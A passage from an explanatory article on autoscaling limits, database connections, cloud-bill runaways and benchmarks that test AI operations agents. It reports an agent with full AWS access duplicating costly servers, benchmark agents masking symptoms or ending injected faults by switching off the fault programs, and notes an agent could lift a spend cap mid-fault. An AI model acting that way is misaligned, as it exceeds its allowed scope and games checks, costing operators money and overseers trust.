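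Larger machines don't always help, as the gaming company Roblox found during a 73-hour outage in October 2021 (Roblox, 2022). Writes to Consul, the program its services use to find one another, normally took less than 300 milliseconds but now typically took 2 seconds. The engineers first suspected faulty hardware and then too much traffic, so they moved Consul to machines with 128 processor cores instead of 64, but it stayed slow. The main cause was a new feature for distributing updates, which made many threads wait for the same shared resource under very heavy reading and writing. The larger machines made this contention worse because they had two processors with separate memory. Going back to 64 cores didn't fix the slowdown either, but writes returned to 300 milliseconds once the engineers switched the feature off. Some Consul servers stayed slow even then because of a second fault, in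 the library that stored Consul's logs. The engineers had enabled the feature on the traffic-routing system the day before the outage, while also adding 50% more machines there to prepare for the end of the year. Roblox's report doesn't separate the effects of those two changes.

Cells guard against limits that nobody knows about yet. Zhu and colleagues found that small tests miss such limits. Few companies can afford a test copy of a fleet with thousands of servers, but they can afford to test one cell. AWS's *REL10-BP03 Use bulkhead architectures* therefore advises teams to load a cell until it breaks, set a maximum size safely below that point and never let a cell exceed it.

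AWS's Lambda service lacked such a maximum in June 2023. On June 13, its front end scaled up automatically to handle an ordinary daily rise in traffic. At 11:49 a.m. one cell grew past a size that no cell had reached before, which triggered a hidden bug. The front end then stopped fully using the computing capacity Lambda assigned to it, and customers' requests failed. Engineers had found the bug by 12:26 p.m. Traffic had fallen by then, so they removed some front-end servers, and direct requests were working normally again by 1:45. AWS disabled the scaling that had triggered the bug while it prepared a fix, and promised to keep every cell within a well-tested size. An agent that responded to the errors by adding front-end servers would have pushed the cell further past the size that triggered the bug.

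Kinesis failed again on July 30, 2024, this time with cells in place. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon Kinesis Data Streams Service Event in Northern Virginia* traces the failure to a new system that distributed work within a cell. One cell handled an unusually large number of streams with very little traffic, and the system assigned too many of them to a few servers. Those servers' status messages became so long that they arrived late and delayed messages from other servers. The system then treated healthy servers as failed and moved their work elsewhere, which overloaded the component that sets up secure connections.

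Errors lasted almost seven hours, and several AWS services that relied on the cell had problems. The other Kinesis cells kept working normally, so the split limited the damage. The engineers first reduced incoming data from less urgent work and then added capacity for connections. In 2015, the DynamoDB engineers also had to cut the load before they could add capacity.

### How replicas use up a database's connections

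Few companies run fleets the size of Kinesis, but many have a database that limits connections. Suppose a service has 20 replicas, each of which can open up to 20 connections to a database that accepts 500. Together they can use 400. If an agent raises the replica count to 30, they can use 600, and under heavy load the database will refuse connections above 500.

| Replicas | Connections per replica | Possible total | Fits within 500? |
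|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 400 | yes |
| 25, during a release | 20 | 500 | just |
| 30 | 20 | 600 | no |
| 30 | 16 | 480 | yes |

The number of replicas reaches 25 if a release starts five new copies before it stops any old ones. *How to Manage Connections Efficiently in Postgres, or Any Database* warns that services often reach their connection limit during a release for this reason. PostgreSQL accepts 100 connections by default, and the article gives a maximum of about 500 for the largest cloud plans it surveyed.

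Other products have much higher limits, but the totals also grow quickly. In Mattermost's workplace chat software, three servers, each with three data sources and up to 300 connections to each source, can open 300 × 3 × 3 = 2,700 connections, according to the company's *MaxOpenConns multiplies across data sources and HA nodes, causing connection exhaustion*. Google's Cloud Run adds copies of a program automatically. Each copy can open 100 connections to a database through the built-in method, according to Google Cloud's *Quotas and limits*, so five busy copies could fill a database that accepts 500.

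An agent might then raise the database's connection limit. This stops the database from refusing connections but can slow every query, because PostgreSQL runs a separate process for each connection and those processes compete for shared data. In the article's benchmark, the same small task took longer as the number of active connections rose from 1 to 1,000.

Suppose 400 connections are busy and each query takes 0.25 seconds. By Little's law, the database completes 400 / 0.25 = 1,600 queries a second. With 500 busy connections, it completes more only if each query takes less than 500 / 1,600 = 0.31 seconds. If the extra load slows queries beyond that, adding replicas reduces the number of customers served.

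The usual remedy is a pooler, a program between the replicas and the database that lets many clients share a smaller number of connections. OpenAI uses one called PgBouncer for the databases behind ChatGPT. Zhang (2026) writes in *Scaling PostgreSQL to power 800 million ChatGPT users* that each database server accepts at most 5,000 connections and that sudden surges had exhausted them in earlier incidents. In the company's tests, PgBouncer also cut the average time to open a connection from 50 milliseconds to 5. A pooler prevents refused connections but adds no database capacity, so requests may still have to wait for a free connection under heavy load.

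Adding database replicas also runs into a shared limit. OpenAI runs nearly 50 read replicas, which answer queries but do not accept changes. The main database sends a record of every change to each replica, so adding one relieves it of some reads but gives it more records to send. Zhang expects that adding replicas indefinitely would eventually overload the main database. OpenAI is testing a design in which some replicas pass the changes on to others.

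Even with enough connections, more replicas can overload a downstream service by sending it more requests. *DeepScaler* (2023), which proposes a method for scaling many services together, calls this "bottleneck shifting". A service that is short of capacity limits how many requests it sends to other services, and adding replicas raises that limit. Dashtbani and Tahvildari (2025), in *Key Considerations for Auto-Scaling*, tested autoscalers on a demonstration shop whose login page calls a user service and then a shopping-cart service. In one test, the user service was slow and the cart service was fast. They warn that scaling out only the user service can overload the cart service and leave the login page too slow.

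They also found that starting many replicas of the cart service at once used so much processor time that it could slow other programs on the same machines. They recommend limiting how fast an autoscaler creates replicas. *DeepScaler* proposes scaling connected services together, which works for services that can grow but not for a database with a fixed number of connections.

An agent can check the number of connections against known limits before it adds a replica. The count should include connections from the extra copies that run during a release and from other services that use the same database. Unknown limits are harder to allow for. Jones estimates that thousands of limits might apply to a system like Kinesis, and the one that caused the outage was an operating-system setting with no alarm.

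## Automatic scaling and the cloud bill: the Milkie Way case, 2020

Extra replicas cost money even when they cause no technical harm, and an autoscaler can start hundreds of them without human approval. In March 2020 a start-up called Milkie Way ran up a bill of almost $72,000 on Google Cloud while testing a small program. People wrote the faulty program, and Google's conventional automatic scaling, not an operations agent, ran up to 1,000 copies of it.

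### A test program with no stopping rule

*How we accidentally burned $ 72,000 in two hours* is the Milkie Way founder's account of the incident. The company was building a service for publishing public alerts and wanted content before the launch, so the team wrote a scraper, a program that collects text from web pages. The scraper first ran on a Google service that cuts off any job after about nine minutes. To get around this timeout, the team moved it to Cloud Run, which starts copies of a program, called instances, as requests arrive. For each request, the scraper handled one page and sent new requests for the links on it.

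The scraper had no rule for when to stop and didn't check whether it had already visited a page, so two pages that linked to each other could keep it running forever. The number of requests could also grow exponentially. If each page has ten links and takes a second to fetch, one request becomes 10 after a second, 100 after two and 100,000 after five. The only limit on this growth was the maximum in Cloud Run's default settings, which the team had kept. It allowed 1,000 instances with up to 80 requests each, or 80,000 requests at once.

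The instances also read from and wrote to Firestore, a database that belongs to Google's Firebase platform. The founder gives these figures:

| Item | Figure |
|---|---|
| Budget set for the project | $7 |
| Limit on the company's payment card | $100 |
| Database reads | 116 billion |
| Price of reads | $0.06 per 100,000 |
| Database writes | 33 million |
| Running time of all instances | 16,022 hours within one day |
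| Final bill | just under $72,000 |

The 116 billion reads alone cost $69,600 at $0.06 per 100,000, or about 97% of the bill, so the total is plausible. Electropages' *How a Start-Up Received a $75,000 Bill for 2 Hours* (2021) has a higher figure in its title, but the founder's figure is closer to the calculated cost.

The "two hours" in both titles matches the time the bill took to reach its final level after the founder first saw it, the day after the test. The bill was about $5,000 at first, $15,000 five minutes later and $25,000 after 20 minutes. But billing data were about a day late, so those times show when the charges appeared and are weak evidence of when the scraper ran them up. Reads peaked at about a billion a minute. Even at that rate, 116 billion reads would take almost two hours, so the spending took at least that long.

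Database reads made up most of the cost of running an instance. Each instance-hour involved about 7.2 million reads, which cost $4.34, while everything else on the bill came to at most 15 cents. An agent that estimated the cost of more replicas from the price of the servers alone would have underestimated it by a factor of about 30.

The founder calculates that a maximum of two instances would have made the bill 500 times smaller. That is about $144, still 20 times the budget. The founder also suggests that nobody would have noticed the bill if each instance had handled one request at a time. By the same proportional reasoning, that setting alone would have cut the bill to $900 ($72,000 / 80). Both settings together would have cut it to less than $2.

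Google suspended all of the company's projects when the card payment failed, three days before the planned launch. Google took about ten days to respond to the founder's incident report and eventually cancelled the charges.

### How an autoscaler runs away

In Milkie Way's case, more instances produced more work, which triggered more instances. An autoscaler can also keep adding replicas when the amount of work is constant, if it scales on a metric that extra replicas don't improve.

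Kubernetes' standard autoscaler for replicas compares a measured value with a target and calculates

desired replicas = ceiling(current replicas × measured value ÷ target value)

where "ceiling" means rounding up to a whole number. Suppose that 20 replicas use 60% of their processor time on average and the target is 50%. The formula gives 20 × 60 / 50 = 24 replicas. They share the same total work, so each one now uses 50%, and the scaling stops.

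The formula assumes that the measured value falls in proportion as the number of replicas rises. This is true of processor use, because replicas divide the work among themselves. It isn't true of latency when a slow database causes the delay, because every new replica waits for the same database. If latency stays at twice its target, the autoscaler doubles the number of replicas at each step until it reaches its maximum, here 200. In this example, each replica costs $0.10 an hour:

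| Step | Replicas | Latency compared with target | Replicas the formula asks for | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 2 times | 40 | $2 |
| 1 | 40 | 2 times | 80 | $4 |
| 2 | 80 | 2 times | 160 | $8 |
| 3 | 160 | 2 times | 320 | $16 |
| 4 | 200 | 2 times | 400 | $20 |

The extra 180 replicas cost $18 an hour, or $13,140 in a month of 730 hours, and the service handles no more requests than before. It may handle fewer if the new replicas use up the database's connections.

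If latency exceeds its target by less, the replica count still rises, but more slowly. When latency stays 20% above target, the autoscaler goes from 20 replicas to 24, then 29, then 35, and reaches 200 at the thirteenth step. It won't remove replicas while latency remains above the target, so the company pays for 200 until someone repairs the database or changes the settings.

An operations agent could make this worse by raising the maximum. When an alert reports that a service has run at its maximum for an hour, the service appears to need more capacity, and the formula already gives 400. Raising the maximum to 400 would cost another 200 × $0.10 × 730 = $14,600 a month.

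If latency hasn't moved after the first step doubles the replica count from 20 to 40, a shortage of replicas is probably not the cause, and the scaling can stop there. Running the 20 extra replicas for ten minutes to find out costs about 33 cents. Scaling on processor use would also avoid this loop, since replicas waiting for a database use little processor time.

### An AI agent's bill, May 2026

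AI agents have since run up large cloud bills too. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) describes an agent whose operator wanted an index of DN42, a hobbyist network where people practise running the technology behind the internet's backbone. On May 9, 2026, the agent asked the network's administrators to register it. It mentioned a deadline of the following week, when its key to Amazon's cloud would expire.

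According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026), the operator had given the agent full access to an AWS account. The agent decided that scanning the network required five large servers with 48 virtual processors each, plus load balancers and other services. It then applied its template (a file listing the resources AWS should create) several times, which duplicated the whole set. The operator noticed about a day later, when AWS charged the card $6,531.30. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894. Members of the community estimated that a server rented for $5 a month could have done the job.

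This agent was running a scan and had no failing service to repair, so the case doesn't show how often operations agents buy too much capacity. DN42's members also played tricks on it, which may have affected its behavior. Still, both of its mistakes could happen in operations work. It chose a server size without first measuring what a small server could do, and it repeated an operation that wasn't idempotent, so every attempt added more servers to the bill.

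The operator concluded that the next attempt would need a better agent, but a limit on what the agent could create would have been more dependable. Tobias Schmidt, an AWS consultant quoted by InfoQ, recommends blocking expensive server types for any account an agent uses.

### Why a budget alert comes too late

In most cloud accounts, reaching a budget threshold triggers an alert but doesn't stop spending. Milkie Way's founder received three emails within minutes of one another. The first was about Google moving the company from a free Firebase plan to a paid one, the second about the project exceeding its $7 budget, and the third about the card payment failing. The card's $100 limit didn't cap the bill either, because the company still owed Google for everything it had used.

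The alert can't go out until the billing data arrives, and Google's data reached Milkie Way at least 24 hours late. When the invoice arrived, the Firebase dashboard still showed 42,000 reads and writes for the month, which was within the free allowance. InfoQ reports that AWS's billing data can also be delayed by up to 24 hours. AWS's budget tool uses the same data, so even its automatic actions can start a day late.

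The money spent during a delay equals the rate of spending multiplied by the length of the delay. In the autoscaler example, $18 an hour for 24 hours comes to $432. At Milkie Way's peak, the reads cost $600 a minute, so the scraper could use up the whole budget in less than a second, too fast for a person to respond to an alert and keep the bill near $7.

Attackers have exploited the same delay. InfoQ describes a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month and was charged $14,000 in a single day after someone stole its access keys and used them to run AI models. *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget*, in Tom's Hardware, describes an attacker who sent more than 60,000 requests overnight with a key that an AI consultant had left in a published project.

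Alerts on usage arrive much sooner than alerts on cost. AWS's activity log records the creation of a server within minutes, but its cost may take a day to appear, so InfoQ advises teams to set alerts on creation. Milkie Way's founder says Google's usage monitoring lags by three to four minutes. With a four-minute delay, the runaway autoscaler would waste about $1.20 before the alert. Milkie Way's scraper could still have run up $2,400 in charges, so a program that can scale this fast also needs a low maximum.

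### Which services can stop spending

Google long left customers to build their own spending limits. Google Cloud's *Abrechnung der Nutzung mit Benachrichtigungen deaktivieren* provides a script that turns off a project's billing when a budget notification arrives. These notifications arrive late, so the script also acts late. Google Cloud described such home-made limits as destructive and slow to adjust when it announced an alternative, the spend cap.

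Google first introduced spend caps for the Gemini API, which lets programs use its AI models, on March 16, 2026, according to PPC Land (2026). On July 28 it opened a preview of caps for more of its cloud, according to *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls* (Nambi, 2026).

Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* explains how spend caps work. A customer sets a monthly amount for one service in one project. Google estimates the cost from list prices, without waiting for the final bill, and sends emails at 50%, 80% and 100% of the amount. Once the estimate exceeds the cap, Google blocks new use of that service in that project. Requests already in progress finish, and the customer pays for them and for anything else spent before the block takes effect. Nambi says caps on AI services take effect within minutes. If Google has no fast estimate for a service,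 the cap takes effect only after the ordinary billing data arrives.

The caps cover the Gemini API, Cloud Run, Cloud Run functions and Google's platform for building AI agents, but not Firestore. A cap on Cloud Run would have stopped the scraper and its Firestore reads, but only Cloud Run's own charges, at most $2,400 of the bill, would have counted toward it. By the time those charges reached $7, the reads would have cost at least $200, and each further minute of delay could have added $600. The company would probably have lost hundreds or a few thousand dollars instead of $72,000.

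A cap would do less for the 200 replicas in the autoscaler example. If they run on rented servers, they are persistent resources, and Google's caps don't pause them or stop their charges. The autoscaler's own maximum is the more useful limit for these replicas.

A spending cap limits the bill by stopping the service. A Cloud Run program that reaches its cap stays blocked until somebody lifts the cap or the next month begins, and it can take up to an hour to recover fully. Vercel, a web hosting company, can pause all of a customer's projects when spending reaches a chosen amount. That suits a hobby site or a test account, but a shop could lose more in sales than it saves on servers. Google's caps are narrower, so a team can limit an experiment while its other systems keep running, if the experiment has its own project.

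To an operations agent, a capped service looks like an outage, and lifting the cap clears the errors. This is risky under Google's design, because if someone lifts a cap by hand without also raising its amount, it won't trigger again that month. An agent with permission to edit budgets could therefore switch off the protection while the fault that used up the money continues.

Automatic stops can also act on wrong data. On July 16, 2026, a faulty configuration change at AWS began inflating customers' estimated costs, in some cases to more than a quadrillion dollars (The Stack, 2026). Some customers received false budget alerts. AWS's own alarms detected the problem within eight minutes, but they neither stopped the calculation nor alerted its engineers, and the wrong estimates stayed up until the morning of July 18. A script that shut down services at a set estimated cost could have taken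 healthy ones offline. Some of the false estimates were only several times too high, which made them harder to reject than the absurd ones because a real runaway could produce a similar bill. Comparing the estimate with the number of running replicas would help an agent distinguish a billing error from a real runaway, because a billing error does not change the number of replicas.

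## Operations agents under test: the SREGym and SRE-Marathon benchmarks

People and conventional automation handled most of the outages described so far, so those cases can't show how AI agents behave. Two benchmarks from 2026, SREGym and SRE-Marathon, test agents by having them repair live test systems that researchers have deliberately broken. Neither counts how often agents raise a limit, so the evidence comes from overall repair rates and individual runs that the researchers examined closely.

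### How SREGym tests an agent

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), first published in May, contains 90 problems. Each one starts a working application, such as a hotel booking site or a web shop, on Kubernetes and sends it user traffic. The benchmark then introduces a fault, such as a wrong port number, a code bug or a failing disk. The agent can read measurements, logs and request records, and it can change the system with Kubernetes' command-line tool.

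The agent first submits a written diagnosis and later reports that it has finished the repair. SREGym grades the two separately.

An AI model grades the diagnosis by comparing it with the true cause. It answers nine yes-or-no questions, three each on where the fault is, what the fault is and which components it affects. A diagnosis needs seven "yes" answers to pass, so one that gets the location and affected components right but the fault itself completely wrong scores six and fails. The model and a human expert reached the same verdict on 95 of 100 sampled diagnoses.

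Each problem has its own program that grades the repair. It checks whether the fault is gone and the application is healthy again, using measurements such as the share of user requests that succeed.

Clark and colleagues tested one specialised operations agent, STRATUS, and two general coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Each combination of agent and model had three attempts at every problem, with 30 minutes per attempt. The researchers then repeated the tests with "noise", meaning brief, unrelated disturbances such as a replica that crashes and comes back by itself.

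| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair | Both | Both, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRATUS, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 78.5% | 54.8% | 39.6% |
| STRATUS, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 40.4% | 27.4% | 26.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 75.6% | 60.7% | 53.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 63.7% | 53.3% | 45.9% |

Noise made diagnosis worse for all four combinations, because the agents tended to treat the first plausible abnormality they found as the cause. Noise affected repairs less. STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6 dropped from 78.5% to 61.1% on repairs, but the other three combinations changed by less than two percentage points.

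### Successful repairs after a wrong diagnosis

The agents repaired the system in 68% to 89% of runs when the first diagnosis was correct, and in 22% to 62% when it was wrong.

STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6, run without noise, had the highest rate of repair after a wrong diagnosis, at about 62%. Across its 270 runs (three attempts at each of 90 problems), it misdiagnosed the problem in 104 and still repaired the system in 64 of those. It repaired the system in 212 runs overall, 148 of them after a correct diagnosis, so 30% of its successful repairs followed a wrong diagnosis. For the other three combinations, that share was between 16% and 32%.

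These figures don't measure how often agents cover up symptoms, because a repair passes only if the fault is gone. Clark and colleagues saw two common patterns in these runs. In one, the agent recognised a symptom and applied a familiar remedy that fixed the fault, without working out why. In the other, the agent found that the failure persisted, dropped its first explanation and tried another. STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6 averaged 3.8 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a correct one, so persistence probably explains many of its successes.

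Repairing a system without a correct diagnosis is the riskier pattern outside a benchmark, where no program checks whether the fault is gone. Such repairs were also most common on unfamiliar faults. SREGym has 13 problems of kinds that earlier benchmarks lacked, including hardware faults and failures with several causes. Without noise, Claude Code repaired the system in 29 of its 39 runs on these problems, but it had diagnosed the fault correctly in only 11 of those 29.

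On average, the agents ran 19 to 28 read-only commands before their first change. Claude Code and Codex most often restarted a service (29% to 40% of their changes). STRATUS most often edited the configuration directly (39% to 41%). Such an edit can raise a memory limit or replica count, but it can also correct a wrong port number. The dedicated command for changing replica counts is not among the five most frequent kinds of change for STRATUS or Codex. Clark and colleagues didn't sort the edits by setting, so the share that raised limits is unknown.

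### What a benchmark accepts as a repair

An agent's score depends heavily on how the benchmark defines success. Clark and colleagues report that a generic restart loop can "solve" 8 of the 18 repair problems (44%) in ITBench, an earlier benchmark. Without diagnosing anything, the loop restarts pods (the Kubernetes units that hold running containers) until the alert clears, which leaves the defect in place.

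A limit increase could pass the same kind of test for the same reason. Google's AI Operator and Datadog's verification step also rely on a cleared alert, so the weakness extends beyond benchmarks.

SREGym examines the state of the running system instead of its alerts. It also hides the programs that cause the faults. In the earlier benchmarks ITBench and AIOpsLab, an agent could end the failure by finding such programs and switching them off, which would be impossible in a real outage.

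Slow faults are hard to grade even with this approach. The leaking program from the section on memory limits grows by 20 MiB an hour, or 10 MiB in a 30-minute run. After a limit increase, every measurement of the application's health would look normal until long after the run ended. A grader can detect the remaining fault only by checking whether the program still leaks.

### Agents that blamed memory

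Clark and colleagues describe several runs in which an agent settled on a wrong explanation. Two of them involve memory limits.

In the first problem, the benchmark removed an environment variable (a named setting that a program reads when it starts) that the front end of a demonstration web shop needed to send requests. Neither STRATUS nor Claude Code inspected the front end in any run of this problem. Claude Code focused on the system that records the path of each request. STRATUS found a different program with a low memory limit, treated this as the cause and raised the limit, which left the variable missing.

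These demonstration applications normally have low memory limits, so an agent that reads the configuration will find one whether or not it is related to the failure. Many real systems are probably similar, since teams often set tight limits to save money.

In the second problem, an agent kept to the memory explanation despite contrary evidence. The benchmark set an invalid password on Valkey, an in-memory database. A service that depended on the database could no longer log in, so it crashed. Agents often blamed a shortage of memory because the containers had low memory limits. But they had also seen a basic network check reach the database while the service's own connection failed, which fits a rejected password much better than a lack of memory. In one run, the agent listed the command that sets the password as a possible cause several times and still chose memory.

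Checking whether Kubernetes had recorded an out-of-memory kill would have helped here. If it hasn't recorded one, an agent has good grounds to doubt that a higher memory limit will stop the crashes.

Agents also mistook a hardware fault for a software or load issue. One problem simulates a disk that sometimes returns errors when a program reads a file, which makes the databases on that machine crash. None of the nine runs without noise earned more than two of the nine points for diagnosis. The agents blamed dropped connections, poor error handling in the application, or user traffic overwhelming a cache, and none proposed checking the disk. An agent that blamed traffic might well have added replicas, which would not repair the disk.

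Clark and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate a pattern and don't report how many runs ended with an unnecessary limit increase. The cases show that agents make this mistake, but they are weak evidence of how often it happens.

### Problems where a higher limit is part of the repair

SREGym also contains metastable failures like those in the section on retries. One uses a hotel booking application with a timeout of 50 milliseconds and a retry count of 30. The benchmark sends it 3,000 requests a second and then briefly overloads its processors.

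If every attempt fails, each request becomes 31 attempts, and demand can reach 3,000 × 31 = 93,000 attempts a second. If callers retry immediately, they use up all 31 attempts in 31 × 0.05 = 1.55 seconds, so a two-second processor overload is enough to cause the full retry storm. By the earlier rule for safe loads, the application would need a normal capacity of 93,000 requests a second to be certain of recovering by itself.

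Each of SREGym's metastable problems combines a fault in the application, such as bad retry settings, with a cap on its processor time or memory. The cap produces no errors, so an agent can find it only by reading the configuration. According to Clark and colleagues, the full remedy includes correcting the application's settings, lifting the cap and restarting the application.

Raising the limit is therefore part of the right fix here. It would be a poor fix on its own, because callers would still make up to 31 attempts per request and the next overload could start another storm.

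No agent identified both causes in any run. The agents usually found the bad application settings and missed the cap. Codex found the cap once, but dismissed the application's settings as a consequence of it. In some runs, the agent still restored the service by correcting the settings and restarting the affected programs. The cap presumably does less harm once the extra load has gone, though it still leaves the system with little spare capacity.

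Another metastable problem uses Go's GOGC setting to make programs collect garbage far too often. In one run, the agent never checked this setting. It saw a delay of about 300 milliseconds between two services, although the second service finished its work in microseconds. It concluded that a network rule was adding 150 milliseconds in each direction and tried to remove the rule, which didn't exist. A longer timeout would also have fitted this wrong diagnosis, and it would have hidden the delay.

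Sometimes the memory limit really is too low, but raising it in the configuration template has no effect. *Jev-Driven SRE Diagnosis* (Su, Pial and colleagues, 2026) describes such a fault from SREGym-Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark. The front end of a social network kept running out of memory. Its template specified 256 MiB, but each new pod had only 16 MiB because the limit was rewritten by an admission webhook, a program that can alter a pod's settings as Kubernetes creates it.

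If an agent doubles the limit in the template to 512 MiB but the webhook always writes 16 MiB, the new pods still get 16 MiB and still crash. Datadog's memory fix could fail in the same way, because it edits the limit in the configuration repository. Correcting or removing the webhook gives the pods the 256 MiB that the team intended.

Su and colleagues diagnosed this fault correctly in all five attempts, without a conventional AI agent. Ordinary code collected information about the system, compared each running pod with its template and summarised the differences. A small, fast model called Jev then chose the likely cause from a list. Across 21 faults with five attempts each, 80 of the 105 diagnoses passed, and the median time was 14.6 seconds. The method doesn't attempt repairs. In the webhook case, much of the diagnosis came from comparing pods with their templates, a routine check that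 any operations agent could make before it changes a memory limit.

### Many faults at once: SRE-Marathon

An agent in SREGym is told that something is wrong and has half an hour to deal with it. On-call engineers often face several incidents at once, with no list of what has failed. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in this harder situation.

Each run introduces about 60 faults at an increasing rate over an hour, then none for the next half hour. On average, about six faults are active at once, rising to as many as 11 at the peak. Every two minutes the benchmark calls the agent, gives it the full history of alerts and allows it up to 110 seconds to act. The agent can restart a service, undo a release, edit the configuration, change the replica count or repair the code. The benchmark removes each fault after 4 to 12 minutes, so an agent gets about two to six chances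 to repair it.

The researchers tested nine AI methods, each with two inexpensive models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. They also tested a script called Runbook, which uses no AI. A method earns credit first for grouping the alerts that belong to a fault, then for finding the cause, and then for repairing the fault. The best score was 41.3 out of 100, and nearly all the credit came from the first two steps. No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults, which is one or two per run.

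The time pressure explains part of this. Tian and colleagues also ran a basic agent, ReAct, on shorter schedules in which the faults stayed until the end. It repaired 50% of the faults in runs with five and 18% in runs with ten, compared with 0.6% in the full runs. The short runs differed in other ways too, so the effect of the number of faults alone isn't clear.

In one full run, Claude Code correctly identified the service that had a faulty release. It made two configuration changes that didn't help and proposed a third, which the benchmark's safety rules blocked. It then rolled back the release, but only two minutes before the benchmark removed the fault, which was too late for the repair to take effect. In another run, Keep-agent, the highest-scoring method, rolled back a similar release about three minutes after the fault began, and the service recovered.

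Agents often chose the wrong remedy. ReAct with Kimi K2.5 executed 46 actions in its three full runs, and 44 of them targeted services with an active fault that the agent never repaired. Tian and colleagues conclude that the methods that act usually reach the right service but apply a remedy that doesn't fix it. This is consistent with agents treating symptoms, but the researchers don't report how many of the failed remedies were restarts, limit increases or something else.

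Runbook, a short table of rules, increases a service to two replicas when none is available, when traffic is high or when a new pod is waiting for a machine. This fixed response can fail because it treats only the symptom. If a release with a faulty image name leaves a service with no working replica, a second replica would use the same name and fail too. Even so, Runbook had the highest repair rate of all, 2.4%, and the second-highest score, so the AI agents were not clearly better than it.

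The benchmark counts a repair, even a temporary one, if the symptom disappears and stays away until the benchmark removes the fault. If a program leaks 20 MiB a minute, raising its memory limit by 240 MiB delays the crash by 12 minutes, the longest that any fault lasts, so the increase could count as a repair. Repair rates are so low, though, that such cases can't have added much to them.

### When users fare worse than with no agent

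Tian and colleagues also measured the effect on users. They counted the requests that failed or took longer than 2.5 seconds, then divided that count by the count from a run with the same faults but no agent. In their example, the run without an agent has 240 such requests, so an agent that leaves 120 scores 50%. An agent that leaves 300 scores 125%, meaning users would have been better off without it.

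In 7 of the 19 combinations of method and model, users fared worse than with no action. The table shows six of the nine AI methods:

| Method | Repaired, Kimi K2.5 | Bad requests compared with no action | Repaired, GPT-5.6 Luna | Bad requests compared with no action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAG | 0% | 150.5% | 0% | 93.5% |
| COCA | 2.3% | 132.3% | 1.1% | 87.6% |
| Codex | 1.1% | 131.7% | 2.3% | 85.6% |
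| Claude Code | 0% | 103.1% | 0% | 80.7% |
| ORBIT | 0% | 92.8% | 0% | 98.6% |
| Keep-agent | 1.7% | 92.1% | 1.7% | 84.5% |

Tian and colleagues don't attribute the harm done by agents to limit increases or to any other type of action. An agent can cause harm by restarting healthy services or changing the wrong setting. RAG, which had the worst result, executed 68 actions with Kimi K2.5, and 47% of them hit services with no active fault.

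Some of the differences must also be due to chance. ORBIT never changed anything in the system, so its figure should have been 100%, yet with Kimi K2.5 it did 7% better than no action. Another method, OpsMem, scored 124.3% with that model after taking only five actions in three runs. Either those few actions were very harmful or the measurement varies a lot from run to run. The researchers compared every method with a single recording of each application without an agent, so a result a few points above or below 100% means little, though a figure of 150% is harder to explain by chance.

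### Newer models

The models in both studies are no longer the strongest available, and scores on SREGym-Lite have risen quickly. *Introducing Devin Oncall* (Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists the best published result for each model on SREGym-Lite's 17 faults, where success requires both a correct diagnosis and a working repair. Claude Sonnet 5 reached 45.1%, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 reached 76.5%, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 reached 100%. The two perfect scores come from tests of Devin Oncall, an operations agent, run by the company that makes it. A competing agent, CloudThinker, also reached 100% with GPT-6 Astra.

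Different agents produced these scores, so the models don't account for all of the improvement. With only 17 faults, each one changes the score by about six percentage points. Still, the rise is too large to dismiss, and an agent built on a current model would probably avoid many of the mistakes that Clark and colleagues observed. How these models would do on all 90 problems, especially the metastable ones, remains an open question.

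In October 2026 Datadog introduced Scout 1.0, a model that investigates alerts for its Bits agent. The company trained it on simulated incidents with known causes. *Datadog launches Scout 1.0 for production issue checks* (Sugue, 2026) reports that Datadog found it competitive with leading models on SREGym at no more than half the cost.

Real incidents are still much harder than the small benchmark. ResolveAI, another company that sells operations agents, tested its own model, SRE-1, on 49 difficult cases it picked from live production systems. A single investigation found the cause in 38.8% of attempts, up from 6.9% before training, according to Business News This Week's *ResolveAI Launches SRE-1 Production AI Model*. Five investigations combined matched the strongest general model the company tested. The average alert should be easier than these cases.

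Rachleff and colleagues report that agents in production still stop at the first plausible cause until an engineer tells them to look deeper. They also report that earlier agents attempted large code changes when rolling back a release or adding capacity would have been enough. In some incidents, those agents may have failed to raise limits when they should have. To prevent hasty conclusions, Devin Oncall runs a second agent that reviews the first one's reasoning during the investigation. Among other errors, it checks for ignored evidence that contradicts the diagnosis, the mistake that led agents in SREGym to blame memory for a rejected password.

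## Undoing changes that make things worse: the STRATUS agent

An agent that often picks the wrong fix does less damage if it can undo it. In *STRATUS*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) describe an operations agent that checks the system's health after each repair attempt. If the attempt failed, the agent undoes the changes and tries something else. Clark and colleagues credit this mechanism for STRATUS's high repair rate on SREGym.

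### Four agents and one rule

STRATUS divides the work among four agents:

- The detection agent notices a failure and records the state of the system.
- The diagnosis agent locates the fault and looks for its cause.
- The mitigation agent plans a repair and runs the commands.
- The undo agent reverses those commands.

Ordinary code decides which agent runs next. The detection and diagnosis agents can only read.

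Chen and colleagues treat each repair attempt as a transaction, a database term for a group of changes that the system either keeps or reverses as a whole. They measure how bad a state s is with a severity score:

µ(s) = w₁ · |A| + w₂ · |V| + w₃ · |L|

Here |A| is the number of alerts, |V| is the number of broken service-level agreements (promises to customers about speed or availability), and |L| is the number of unhealthy machines. The weights can be any positive numbers. A complete outage, written ⊥, has infinite severity.

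STRATUS keeps an attempt if

s_post ≠ ⊥ and µ(s_post) ≤ µ(s_pre)

where s_pre and s_post are the states before and after it. In plain words, the system must still be running, and its total severity must be no higher than before. Otherwise the undo agent reverses the whole attempt. The researchers call the resulting guarantee transactional no-regression: if the severity was b when the agent detected the failure, it is never above b between attempts.

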